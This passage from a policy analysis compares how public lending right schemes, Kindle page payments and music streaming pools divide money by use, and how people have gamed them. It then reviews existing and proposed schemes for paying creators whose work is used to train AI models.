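| 10% to a social fund | €6,300 | €2,700 | €1,800 | €1,200 |

Germany and France use some of their PLR money to support authors' pensions and health insurance, which Richly reports has been an important help. Iceland and Sweden also distribute one part of their money by use and another by social or cultural criteria. Norway goes furthest. It sets the total by the number of books that libraries hold, but spends the money on social and cultural funds for authors, including grants and scholarships, rather than paying individuals for use, so overcounting one author's books does not take money from another. Italy similarly pays only organisations that represent authors.

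Schemes must also set each contributor's share of the payment. In Britain a translator gets 30 per cent of the payment for a printed book. For an audiobook the writer usually gets 60 per cent, and the narrator and the producer 20 per cent each.

Estonia sets different values per unit of use for different kinds of contributor. ERR News' *27 authors earn this year's top lending payout* (2026), from the country's public broadcaster, lists €1.48 for authors of original-language works, €0.71 for designers and €0.34 for translators. Further multipliers adjust for co-authors and the amount of illustration. As a result, payment per loan can vary widely. The designer Villu Koskaru had the most loans of anyone in 2025, 118,086, but isn't listed among those who received the maximum of €8,368, which means at most about 7 cents a loan. The writer Kairi Look received €6,409 for 6,238 loans, or just over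 a euro each.

Richly recommends basing such weights on evidence about who contributes what, but that evidence can become dated. Germany once commissioned a study of the proportions of text and images in borrowed books. Repeating the study proved difficult, so the collecting societies have agreed to keep the same split.

Lending schemes differ in how long they pay after an author dies, and shorter periods leave more money for living authors. British PLR lasts for up to 70 years after the author's death, and the owner can sell it or leave it to anyone. Swedish heirs collect for as long as copyright lasts, while heirs in New Zealand are paid only in the year after the death. Iceland pays half the usual sum to spouses and to children under 18, and nothing to other heirs. Canada closes the author's file, which ends the payments.

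### Who gets how much

| | UK, 2024/25 | Canada, 2024–25 | Estonia, loans in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of use | Loans | Presence in library catalogues | Loans |
| Money paid | £6.54m | C$14.79m | €1.40m |
| Recipients | 24,992 | 18,465 | 2,115 |
| Average payment | £262 | C$801 | €663 |
| Cap | £6,600 | C$4,500 | €8,368 |
| Payments at the cap | 311 at most (1.2%) | 571 (3.1%) | 27 (1.3%) |
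| Their share of the money | 31% at most | 17% | 16% |

The British number is an upper limit because the top band in the British Library's figures runs from £5,000 to £6,600. 19,039 people, or 76 per cent of recipients, got less than £100. The 704 people who got at least £2,500 were 2.8 per cent of recipients and received between 39 and 61 per cent of the money.

These are also the last British payments based on a sample. The British Library has collected loan data from every UK public library since 1 July 2025, so the culture department's description of a sample is correct for 2024/25 but not for later years. But one passage in the British Library's guide still mentions a sample.

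Canada's payments are much more even than Britain's. Half of the recipients got C$399.56 or less and together received 12 per cent of the money, according to the Public Lending Right Program's *Creator Payments 2024-25* (2025). The cap explains only part of this. The Canadian scheme also counts a library with 50 copies of a thriller the same as a library with one, so even the most popular novel earns no more than C$491.76 a year. A sole author needs at least ten titles to reach the C$4,500 maximum, so the cap affects authors with a great many books rather than, as in Britain, those with a great many readers.

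Paying by title can tempt people to register many books, especially now that software can write them. The Canadian commission has limited each person to 20 new titles a year, to prevent waves of ineligible claims as AI-generated publishing grows. It describes the limit as a precaution and doesn't report that such a wave has occurred. A registered title earns nothing unless a sampled library holds it, so someone with 500 machine-written novels would still need those libraries to stock them. But the programme would have to spend time checking the 500 claims even if no library held the books.

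### Language, residence and nationality

Richly's summary lists nine schemes that pay only writers in a particular language, eight that pay only residents and six that pay only nationals. The country-by-country table in the same study shows nine, nine and seven, respectively. Several countries have more than one of these rules and, according to the table, 16 of the 35 have at least one.

Denmark pays authors only if they write in Danish. (Another of Richly's tables marks Denmark as paying translated books' original authors, which is hard to reconcile with that rule.) The Danish page count also favours novelists over poets, unless another weight corrects for it. Denmark pays musicians and audiobook narrators too. The largest of these payments in 2026 was 54,946 kroner, according to the Danish culture agency's list, *Bibliotekspenge for musik og lyd 2026* (Slots- og Kulturstyrelsen, 2026).

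Sweden has a language rule and a residence rule. It pays the translators of translated books but not their original authors, so when a Swede borrows an American crime novel in translation, only the translator is paid. Richly's table doesn't show whether an author must meet both conditions or just one, so it leaves unclear whether a novelist who lives in Malmö and writes in Arabic would qualify. The table marks Australia as restricted to nationals and to residents, but meeting either condition is enough there. Australian citizens qualify wherever they live, and so do foreigners who ordinarily live in Australia.

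Canada restricts payment by nationality and residence, and in 2024–25 it paid 459 authors who lived abroad. It accepts books in any language. In practice, though, payment depends on what the sampled libraries hold:

| Language of new title | Eligible | Found in libraries | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,363 | 2,269 (67%) | C$581,627 |
| French | 2,397 | 2,091 (87%) | C$551,103 |
| Bilingual | 28 | 21 (75%) | C$3,170 |
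| Other | 100 | 11 (11%) | C$1,076 |

The formula gives French titles no bonus, yet they do better than English ones, and new books in other languages earn almost nothing. A country that wanted to support writers in those other languages would need to weight their books explicitly or sample more libraries that buy them.

#### How far the law allows this

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires each member country to protect foreign works as it does its own. Lawyers disagree about whether this principle, called national treatment, covers public lending right (PLR). If it did, a small country whose libraries are full of translations would have to send most of its PLR money abroad.

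In the 1990s the secretariat of the World Intellectual Property Organization suggested that member countries had in practice accepted an exception for library lending, though they never wrote one into the treaty. The organisation's director general said at the time that everything depended on how a country formulated the right. If a separate law outside copyright created it, it would be difficult to argue that national treatment applied. Britain created its right through a separate law of this kind in 1979.

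Members of the European Union have less freedom because the lending directive requires them to pay at least authors, though it lets them pursue their own cultural aims. The European Commission discussed the language and residence rules intensively with governments but never challenged them in court, so the rules remain in place without a court having approved them. Countries can reduce the effect of these rules through agreements in which collecting societies pay each other's authors.

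A country that wanted an AI payment to favour its own writers would face the same drafting choice. It could defend that preference more easily in a cultural support scheme than in a right under copyright law.

### A right or a subsidy

In its guide to PLR, the British Library describes the scheme as "a legal right to payment". Its advice on value added tax in the same guide is that PLR is not a royalty, because the author receives "a share of a subsidy or grant". HMRC taxes PLR income in the same way as income from copyright.

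Those who see PLR as a right think authors should be paid in proportion to how much their books are used. On that view, a cap is hard to defend, because the millionth loan of a bestseller is as much a use as the first. Favouring British authors is also hard to defend, because a British reader gets as much pleasure from an American novelist's book as from a British one.

The cultural argument rests on the money being public. Popular authors already earn well from sales, while a writer in a small language has the same production costs as one in English and far fewer buyers to cover them. If the purpose is to keep such writers working, a pound does more for a poet than for a popular crime writer. A minister might also find it politically hard to explain why taxpayers had paid a bestselling author £124,000 for library loans.

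A fair objection to counting loans in a cultural policy is that they are a poor guide to literary merit. The Estonian writer Look told ERR News that they mostly reflect a demand for entertainment. Norway gives grants instead, but someone has to choose who gets them. One advantage of counting loans is that no committee has to decide whose novel deserves support.

In practice neither side holds strictly to its position. The European Writers' Council, which wants creators paid for every use of their work, accepts cultural support schemes as long as the payment is more than symbolic. It also wants to limit the share of a country's fund that goes abroad under agreements between collecting societies, to protect writers in developing countries and those who write in small languages. This limit has a cultural aim, and it would mean that some use of foreign writers' work earns less than its full share.

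Australia's scheme combines compensation with support for national culture. It pays authors for sales they may lose because libraries hold their books, but only if they are citizens or residents, although foreign authors may lose sales in the same way. When the Australian Government announced A$28.7 million of payments from its public and educational lending right schemes in *Lending rights payments back Australian storytellers* (2026), the arts minister, Tony Burke, argued both that creators should be paid for their work and that Australian stories should stay at the forefront of local collections.

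EIFL, a non-profit that works with libraries in developing countries, joined other library bodies in criticising the draft of Richly's study. In EIFL's *Comments on the Scoping Study on Public Lending Right (SCCR/45/7)* (2024), they object that the draft assumes PLR is a suitable way to encourage creativity in such countries. Denmark spends about $65 per head on public libraries, according to EIFL's *WIPO PLR study is fundamentally flawed*, whereas African public libraries often depend on donated books and serve mainly schoolchildren and students. Paying authors there might leave less money for books.

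### Whether the rules changed any books

Governments and administrators often say these rules encourage new or diverse writing. No published study seems to have tested whether a cap, a sliding scale or a language rule changed what authors wrote, what publishers accepted or what libraries bought.

The available evidence is mostly testimony. Look describes lending payments as an important part of a writer's yearly income in Estonia. A representative of European publishers told Richly that substantial PLR income in the Nordic countries reduces the pressure on publishers to finance projects in advance. Both claims are plausible, but neither identifies a book that would not exist without the payments, and both concern the amount of money more than how a scheme divides it. Most British payments are surely too small to make much difference, since an extra £50 a year would persuade few people to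 write a novel.

Registration figures can be a very misleading measure of how much writers produce. Australian creators and publishers registered 5,264 new books in 2022–23, 19,804 in 2023–24 and 5,863 the year after. The number jumped in 2023–24 because the scheme had started to accept e-books and audiobooks, and people rushed to claim for editions that largely already existed.

A proper study would need a rule that changed, or one that treats similar authors differently, along with a record of publications that doesn't depend on who claims money. Such rules are hard to find because countries rarely change how they distribute the funds, but Canada's 25-year limit is one of the better opportunities. Researchers could compare authors whose titles had just passed the limit in 2018–19 with authors whose titles were a year or two short of it, and use the national library's catalogue to see who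 published more over the next five years. The budget increase that year raised the rate for both groups, so it would distort this comparison much less than it would a before-and-after count. But the lost payments were small, so the study would need thousands of authors to detect an effect.

To study a cap, researchers would want a country that raised it sharply. Authors whose loans had put them far above the old cap would start to earn more for extra loans, while those far below it would see their rate per loan fall slightly. Estonia's latest increase, from €7,924 to €8,368, is too small for this.

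Denmark's page count would allow a neater test of whether payment by the page encourages padding. If it does, books written in Danish should have grown longer after the rule began, relative to Danish translations of foreign books, whose original authors the language rule excludes. The two groups share publishers, libraries and readers. A study of library purchases could compare the same two groups, but librarians have a much weaker incentive to respond to the scheme, because their budget is the same whichever author it favours.

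## How authors and musicians have responded to payment per page or per stream

Commercial platforms, like library lending schemes, divide money by use, but their recipients can inflate the count more easily and earn far more by doing so. An author who keeps borrowing their own book from a British library might add £89 a year to a payment capped at £6,600. Michael Smith, a musician in North Carolina, collected about $8.1 million by using software to play his own songs on streaming services.

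### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited is an Amazon subscription that lets people read as many of its e-books as they like for a monthly fee, which was $9.99 in 2018. Many of the books are self-published. Each month Amazon sets aside a pool of money and divides it among the authors. The pools totaled $267.9 million in 2018, according to the book-marketing company Written Word Media (2019).

In the first year, Amazon paid authors for each borrow once the reader had read 10 per cent of the book. This favoured short books. A reader who gave up on page 30 of a 300-page novel triggered one payment. If the author split the novel into ten instalments of 30 pages, the reader could trigger ten payments by reading three pages of each.

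On 1 July 2015 Amazon began dividing the pool by pages read instead, counting each page only the first time a customer reads it. In its announcement, which BroadwayWorld reprinted, Amazon said it was responding to authors who wanted payment to reflect a book's length and how much of it customers read. The Authors Guild's *Kindle Unlimited Royalty Pool Will Be Paid Per Page Starting July 1* predicted that writers of long books would gain if readers finished them, but that whole classes of authors could lose much of their income.

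The new rule made length valuable. Between July 2015 and November 2024 the US rate stayed between about 0.40 and 0.50 cents a page and averaged 0.455 cents, according to *Amazon KDP Select Program Global Fund (USA)*. A 200-page book that someone reads to the end therefore earns 91 cents, and a 3,000-page book earns $13.65. (This agrees with the figure of about $14 in Axios' *How romance writers hijacked Amazon’s Kindle Unlimited* (2018).)

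The simplest way to get more pages out of a book is to enlarge the type. Amazon anticipated this and introduced a normalised page count that adjusts for type size and line spacing. The adjustment may not have worked perfectly, since Axios still listed big fonts and wide spacing among authors' tricks three years later.

Authors could still add real text. Some put several of their other novels at the back of each new one, which other writers called "book stuffing". Firestar Press (2018), an author's blog, describes the results as "books" of 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

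Hardly anyone would read 3,000 pages of this, but the pages could be counted without being read. *Amazon Unlimited Fraud*, on Schneier on Security, explains that the Kindle registered which page a reader was on, not whether the reader had read it. Authors placed a link at the front of the book, perhaps to promised bonus material, that jumped to the end. According to Quartz, the device then treated the whole book as finished.

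Others used fake readers. Quartz reports that Amazon accused a British service of inflating page counts with bots or click farms, and a person with hundreds of customer accounts of offering authors the same service for 40 per cent of the proceeds. Such schemes could be profitable. At the average rate, an author with their own fake account recovers the $9.99 monthly fee after about 2,200 pages, or one stuffed book. Someone who runs the account for a 40 per cent share needs about 5,500 pages, or two stuffed books.

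Amazon changed its publishing rules in April 2016 to deter these schemes, according to Techdirt's *Amazon Alters Publishing Rules To Deter Kindle Unlimited Scammers*. It also repeatedly revised what counted as a page read, and in April 2018 it sued an author over book stuffing. Its terms already limited bonus material to 10 per cent of a book's length, but Firestar Press complained that Amazon hadn't enforced the limit.

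The evidence for this comes mainly from journalists, authors' blogs and Amazon's accusations. It clearly shows that some authors changed the length and format of their books to suit the rule, but not how many, because nobody seems to have published the distribution of book lengths before and after July 2015.

Amazon still pays authors by the page. It now calls the programme Kindle+ and divides the pool by pages read or listened to, according to its help pages. Audiobooks with a synthetic narrator can also earn from the pool. An author can therefore offer the same text in a second format at very little cost, but the audiobook earns money only if a person or a bot plays it.

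### Two ways to divide subscriptions

Music streaming services mostly use a pro-rata pool. They combine the artists' portion of all subscriptions and divide it among artists in proportion to their streams. Under the main alternative, the user-centric pool, they would divide each subscriber's portion only among the artists that subscriber played.

Suppose a service has two subscribers who each pay €10 a month, of which €7 goes to artists. In one month, Anna plays only a folk singer, 100 times, and Ben plays only a pop star, 900 times. The singer has a tenth of the streams, so a pro-rata pool gives her €1.40 of the €14 and the star €12.60. A user-centric pool gives each artist €7.

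The general relationship follows from the formulas in Yu (2026), in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*. If every subscriber pays the same fee:

user-centric payment / pro-rata payment = average streams per subscriber / average streams per listener of this artist

The second average weights each listener by the share of their listening that goes to the artist. In this example, the average subscriber plays 500 streams and the singer's only listener plays 100, so the singer earns five times as much under the user-centric rule.

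This formula doesn't include the artist's size. An obscure metal band whose few fans play music all day would lose from the user-centric rule, and a famous singer whose fans listen only on Sundays would gain. Size does affect how unusual an audience can be, because millions of listeners will have habits fairly close to the average, while forty listeners may not.

*Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) cites a measurement consistent with this, a 2017 study by Muikku which found that the gap between the two rules widens as the stream count falls. The change can therefore be large as a percentage of a small artist's income but small in money. At half a cent a stream, an artist with 2,000 streams a year earns $10, and doubling that adds $10.

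### When a fake listener pays for itself

The stronger argument for the user-centric rule concerns fraud. Suppose a bot joins Anna and Ben as a third subscriber and plays a fraudster's tracks 9,000 times.

| | Folk singer | Pop star | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata, no bot | €1.40 | €12.60 | – |
| Pro-rata, with bot | €0.21 | €1.89 | €18.90 |
| User-centric, no bot | €7.00 | €7.00 | – |
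| User-centric, with bot | €7.00 | €7.00 | €7.00 |

The bot's subscription costs €10. The fraudster makes €8.90 under the pro-rata rule and loses €3 under the user-centric rule, however many times the bot plays the tracks. More generally, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* that under the user-centric rule nobody can profit by creating fake subscribers, or by paying real subscribers' fees in return for their streams. Both schemes can be profitable under the pro-rata rule.

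Fraud is possible without bots. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks, *Sleepify*, and asked fans to stream it while they slept. With a user-centric pool, those fans could have given the band only their own money.

Yu defends the pro-rata rule on the grounds that platforms remove accounts that play too much. On a large service, a fake account earns its owner money only if:

undetected streams per fake account > average streams per subscriber × cost of the account / amount it adds to the pool

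A fake account that costs €10.50 to run and adds €7 to the pool is profitable only if it plays more than 1.5 times as much as an average subscriber without being detected. In theory, a platform that removes every fake account above that level has no fraud problem.

Yu also proves that total fraud has a limit, because every fake stream lowers the value of all the others. But with the same costs, if fake accounts can stream three times the average without being caught, fake streams could still make up as much as three-quarters of the total. In the model, the artists who cheat are those with few genuine streams, because artists with many would mostly dilute their own earnings.

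### Michael Smith's songs

Smith fits that description. He began in 2017 by using bots to stream his own small catalogue. That October he estimated that he could generate 661,440 streams a day and earn $1,207,128 a year, which is half a cent per stream.

He had too few songs to hide the plays. If he had owned 100 songs, each would have needed about 6,600 plays a day, compared with about three a day for each of 200,000 songs.

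The platforms' anti-fraud measures led Smith to seek more songs. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that places music on streaming services, flagged one of his songs for abuse, and in October it told him it planned to remove his releases. That same month he wrote that he needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams", according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). He turned to the head of an AI music company and a promoter for songs. In December he emailed two partners that they needed many songs quickly to get around the anti-fraud policies, according to the indictment quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*.

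These emails are better evidence than anything in the Kindle record, because Smith stated in writing which rule he was responding to and how.

He eventually had hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and as many as 10,000 bot accounts at a time. In April 2023, his tracks got 80.9 million streams from YouTube Music family plans, compared with 9.3 million for all of Taylor Swift's tracks. Even if all 10,000 accounts were streaming on that one service, each played about 270 songs a day on average.

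Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 and initially alleged that he had taken more than $10 million. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud conspiracy in March 2026 and agreed to give up about $8.1 million. The US Department of Justice announced his 18-month prison sentence on 6 October in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). His was the first US conviction for streaming fraud, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). A Danish court had already imprisoned a man who used bots on 689 tracks.

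Smith's lawyers argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful harm. The judge rightly rejected this as an excuse, but the small size of each artist's loss matters for anyone designing a pool. Smith took about $1.2 million a year from an industry with annual revenue of $27.6 billion, so an artist who earned $50,000 a year from streaming would have lost two or three dollars. Recipients of a fixed pool have a reason to check each other's counts, but in a pool this large each of them loses too little from fraud to do so.

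The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes certain streaming royalties to American songwriters, did act early. It asked how Smith could produce so much music so quickly and withheld his money, but the streaming services kept paying him until his arrest.

### Uploads by the million

Smith needed business partners to get his songs, but anyone can now generate songs with a cheap subscription. The best public figures on the effect come from Deezer, a French streaming service that scans its uploads for AI-generated music.

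*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all the tracks it receives. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent in 2025. It pays no royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

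Deezer's totals are hard to reconcile. It tagged 13.4 million AI tracks during 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, and 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference implies almost 118,000 a day in 2026 rather than 90,000. Perhaps the larger total includes older tracks that Deezer scanned later. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks serious, but other services report something similar. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025.

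It is unclear how many of these uploads exist because of the payment rule. The high rate of fraud suggests that money is a common motive. But music generators became good and cheap during the same period, and many people would make songs with them for fun even if streaming paid nothing.

AI-generated music also has real listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track may mean very little listening, but rules against fake subscribers would not stop AI-generated music from taking a share of the pool through genuine plays.

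### What the platforms had at stake

In all these cases, recipients knew the payment rule and responded to it. The cases provide much less evidence about how a payer behaves when the count determines how much it owes. A music service usually pays out a fixed share of its revenue, so it owes the same total whichever songs its subscribers play. An AI developer that paid for each unit of measured influence would save money whenever the measure went down.

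Amazon's position is less clear, because it chooses the size of the Kindle pool every month. The monthly pool averaged $22.3 million in 2018 and was $25.6 million when Written Word Media reported on it in 2019, while the US rate per page stayed within its narrow range. Amazon seems to have enlarged the pool roughly in proportion to the number of pages read. If so, it is in effect paying a roughly fixed price per page, and it saves money on pages it fails to count.

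Some authors suspected undercounting. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, describes irregularities that they noticed in Amazon's reports in September 2016. The authors had no independent count to compare with Amazon's, and their suspicion doesn't establish that Amazon gained from the irregularities or intended them.

A music service might also steer users towards music that costs it less. In 2022 the newspaper Dagens Nyheter linked more than 800 fictitious artist names to one Swedish label, and found many of these artists on Spotify's official playlists. If Spotify paid less for this music, the case would closely resemble that of a developer that prefers data it doesn't have to pay for, but Music Business Worldwide's summary of the investigation doesn't include what Spotify paid.

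### What limited the gaming, and who paid for it

Since the end of 2023, Spotify's policy has been to pay only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the past year. Spotify leaves out streams of other tracks when it calculates each track's share, so the money they would have earned goes to the tracks that qualify. Like the minimum payments in library lending schemes, the rule eliminates a great many tiny payments.

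It is a weak defence against someone like Smith. A thousand streams a year is fewer than three a day, and his planned 241 million annual streams could have taken 241,000 songs over the line if he had run them all on Spotify. Yu's model suggests that the threshold could even make matters worse. Cheats who already exceed a low threshold ignore it, and if the threshold is slightly higher, they buy just enough extra streams to reach it, which dilutes everyone's payments further. (Yu treats each track as a separate artist and doesn't analyse high thresholds, which might well drive cheats out, along with many honest musicians.)

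How much honest musicians lose depends on how their streams are spread across songs. An album of ten songs with 900 streams each earns nothing. If one song had all 9,000 streams, the album would earn about $45 at half a cent per stream. The loss is small, but it falls entirely on musicians with small audiences.

Switching to a user-centric pool would do more against fake accounts, since it removes the profit even if nobody detects them. It wouldn't help against stolen accounts, because the thief doesn't pay the fee. Small artists with unusually devoted listeners would lose income. The value of a stream would also vary widely. In the earlier example, each play of the folk singer earns 7 cents and each play of the pop star less than one. Ghosh and colleagues propose a modified rule that keeps the protection against fraud and makes pay per stream more even.

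A service could also divide part of the pool by total streams and the rest according to each subscriber's own listening. In Yu's model, if a fake account costs €10.50, adds €7 to the pool and can stream three times as much as the average account, the service can divide at most a quarter of the pool by total streams before fake accounts become profitable.

A platform can use fraud detection under any payment formula, but detection makes mistakes, and people who are wrongly accused may depend on the income. Mad Genius Club (2018), a writers' blog, complained that Amazon tended to act against a broad group of suspects and restore the innocent afterwards. Spotify charges for artificial streams, but musicians can't control who plays their songs, so a small artist whose track ends up in a bot's playlist may struggle to prove that they didn't arrange it.

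The Mechanical Licensing Collective held back payment while it asked questions, which worked better against Smith than the distributor's warning did. This approach requires a delay between use and payment. Amazon already pays authors about 60 days after the end of the month, which leaves some time for checks. An honest author whose account attracts suspicion has to wait even longer.

In July 2026 Deezer also announced that it would delete fully AI-generated tracks that people had tried to monetise with fake streams, or that nobody had played for six months. The six-month rule covers only AI-generated music, so a human songwriter's unplayed songs stay in the catalogue, provided that Deezer's software correctly identifies them as human-made.

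## Payment schemes for AI training, in operation and proposed

A streaming service can count how often each song plays, but nobody has a similar count for the works an AI model learned from. Most schemes that pay for AI training therefore charge the developer a fee or a share of revenue, and divide the money according to something easier to count.

So far, AI companies have mostly negotiated licences one by one. The British Film Institute counted more than 79 such deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). Many of them don't cover training. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), an economics report for the French culture ministry's copyright council, gives the example of a deal between the AI developer Mistral and the news agency AFP. The deal lets Mistral's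 products look up AFP's articles, but Mistral may not train on them and must disconnect the archive when the contract ends.

A few schemes work more like a pool:

| Scheme | What the payer owes | How recipients share it | Does anyone measure influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NL (Dutch language model) | Half of net licence revenue | A "usage-based" key | Unclear |
| Shutterstock Contributor Fund (stock images) | Part of the fees that AI developers pay Shutterstock | Number of images in the dataset | No |
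| STIM with Sureel (Swedish music) | Licence fees and a share of revenue | Attribution software | Yes |
| Perplexity (AI search) | 80% of revenue from one subscription | Visits, citations and use by AI agents | No |
| ProRata (AI search) | Half of revenue | Estimated contribution of each source to an answer | Only for sources it retrieves |

### GPT-NL

The research organisation TNO is building GPT-NL with two Dutch public-sector partners, and trains it only on data it has permission to use. The project couldn't afford to buy that permission in advance, according to slides in Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025). Instead, it promised the data's owners half of the revenue from commercial licences, which they can take as money or as access to the model. The other half pays for further development.

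Dutch commercial news publishers are probably the biggest contributors to GPT-NL. They and the news agency ANP supplied more than 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The model's Dutch training text totals less than 55 billion tokens.

Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026) calls the distribution key "usage-based" but doesn't define use, and neither does the project's progress report, TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). Under the withdrawal terms, if a publisher leaves, TNO either stops the publisher's content from reappearing in the model's output or keeps paying until it releases a new version without that content. Paying for as long as the text is in the model would fit a key based on the amount of training text, though it doesn't rule out one based on the model's answers.

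The method of dividing the money would matter a lot to contributors. If it is divided by token count, a newspaper that supplied a tenth of the licensed text gets a tenth of the money, even if nobody asks the model about the news. If it is divided by influence on answers, someone has to measure that influence, and a small legal publisher might earn more than the newspaper.

A miscount would matter much less to TNO, which owes contributors half of net revenue however they divide it. As with the British lending fund, the error would only move money between recipients, though the size of TNO's pool depends on sales.

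Those sales may be small. In early 2026 the project had five pilot users, all funded by the Dutch interior ministry or GPT-NL's own partners, and hadn't set a market price, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). Neither TNO's report nor Open Future's analysis mentions any sum paid to contributors. Suppose the model eventually earns €2 million a year after costs, and the contributors' share of €1 million all goes to the news publishers. If their 20 billion tokens amount to 20 million articles, each article earns 5 cents a year.

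Open Future thinks the permission rule keeps sales down. In early tests, GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual questions in Dutch. Apertus, a smaller Swiss model whose developers used the open web but removed the content of owners who had opted out, did far better. The two models differ in other ways, and TNO hadn't finished training GPT-NL, so the comparison can't show how much the permission rule affected the results. But if few people buy a model, half of its revenue will be a small sum.

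### Payment by the image and by the minute

Shutterstock sells image datasets to AI developers and passes on part of the fees to photographers and illustrators, in proportion to how many of their images are in the dataset. Someone with 200 images gets twice as much as someone with 100, whatever the quality of the images.

Farchy and Blain estimate that such a scheme pays $0.0078 per image every six months, or $46 for an average portfolio. Such estimates are rare, and this one comes from only 58 contributors. They seem to have been prolific, since $46 at that rate works out to about 5,900 images each.

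If the same rate applied to all 615 million images in Shutterstock's library, the company would pay about $4.8 million every six months. Farchy and Blain put this at 2.2 per cent of revenue, but the revenue figure they use, $215.3 million, is for a single quarter. The true share would probably be closer to 1 per cent.

Payment by the image rewards volume, much as payment by the page did on Kindle. A photographer who uploads 50 nearly identical sunsets instead of only the best one could earn 50 times as much, if Shutterstock accepts them all. But the 49 extra pictures would earn only 38 cents every six months, so few people would bother unless software did the work.

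Video can be worth far more. Calliope Networks, an American company that licenses footage for AI training, values short formats at $1 a minute and exclusive content at more than $6 a minute ($360 an hour), with a premium for high resolution. Its catalogue roughly doubled to 35,000 hours between August 2024 and early 2025. These prices are for supplying footage and don't depend on how much the footage improves a model.

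### Music and AI search

Music has collecting societies that license large catalogues, and some of them have extended their licences to AI. In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music. The licence relies on software from Sureel to trace generated music back to the songs it draws on. The Canadian society SOCAN works with a similar company, Musical AI. Royalties can be divided only as accurately as the software traces the songs, and its accuracy is still uncertain.

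Germany's GEMA sets its charge without attribution software. Under the licence described in GEMA's *Two components*, a provider pays 30 per cent of its net income from its generative model, regardless of how it used the music in training. A separate charge covers later uses of the generated songs, such as background music in a shop. Because the main charge depends on income, attribution would affect only how songwriters divide the money.

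AI search services can log the sources they consult, which makes payment simpler. In August 2025 Perplexity announced a $5 monthly subscription and promised publishers 80 per cent of the revenue, with an initial pool of $42.5 million. It divides the money according to visits to publishers' pages, citations in answers and use by AI agents. Each subscriber adds $4 a month to the pool. If a subscriber generates 100 countable uses in a month, each use is worth 4 cents, about eight times as much as a music stream.

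ProRata promises publishers half of its revenue and divides it by estimating how much each source contributed to an answer. A newspaper whose report supplied most of the facts would earn more than one that supplied a single date. But the estimate covers only the articles that ProRata retrieved for that answer, not what the underlying model learned in training.

In *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, a position paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Gengrui Zhang argues that data providers should be paid according to their data's measurable effects on a model's outputs. Zhang acknowledges that no scalable and transparent way to do this exists yet, and calls on researchers to develop one that covers every stage of training.

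### Levies on AI revenue

Several proposals avoid the measurement problem by charging a percentage of revenue. In 2026, Mistral called for such a levy on any company that sells AI models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, suggested a rate of 1 to 1.5 per cent, according to European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content*. In return, companies would be safe from lawsuits over training on web content.

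If AI companies earned €20 billion a year from models in the European Union, a levy of 1.5 per cent would raise €300 million, or about 67 cents per inhabitant. Per inhabitant, that is several times the median for public lending right but much less than Denmark spends. Lending right money goes mostly to people who make books, whereas the levy would also have to pay musicians, photographers, journalists and everyone else whose work is online.

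Open Future developed the idea in more detail and consulted Mistral while doing so. Under its proposal, a company would owe a percentage of its EU revenue from supplying access to any model trained on publicly available content, wherever it had trained the model. Owners of such content could no longer opt it out of training. Research and the release of open-source models would be exempt until someone sold access to the models. Open Future does not specify the rate.

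A developer would owe the same percentage whether it trained its model on a little public content or on the whole web, so using slightly less would save nothing. It could avoid the charge only by using no public content, which would be very hard for a general-purpose model.

A company could more easily shrink the revenue that counts, for example by bundling a chatbot with its email service and claiming that customers pay for the email. Open Future lists "deemed model access" among the unsettled questions, and the term presumably covers cases like this.

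The levy would not cover content behind a paywall, which its owner could still license separately. A financial newspaper that expects a good price from AI companies would probably keep its paywall and negotiate. A freelance illustrator who needs clients to see her portfolio can't put it behind a paywall, so she would have to accept whatever the fund pays.

The Indian government's industry department proposed a mandatory licence in a working paper in December 2025. Developers would pay royalties linked to their revenue, and collecting societies would pass the money to registered rightsholders. Paul Keller of Open Future, writing in the online magazine Bot Populi, agrees with basing the charge on revenue but objects that the scheme would pay nothing to Wikipedia, public archives and people who never expected payment, though models learn from them too. Open Future would therefore reserve a fixed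 share of its fund for libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, goes further in separating payment from use. His flat-rate levy would pay creators even if no developer had trained on their work, according to heise's *Legal scholars*. He argues that AI-generated content competes with all of them equally. For example, a translator who kept her work offline can still lose clients to AI translation.

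Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, also wants AI companies to pay a levy once their systems produce work that can replace human work. Collecting societies would receive the money. He warns that a charge on training itself would come too early, before a developer has earned anything. A start-up whose model fails would owe the training charge but not the levy.

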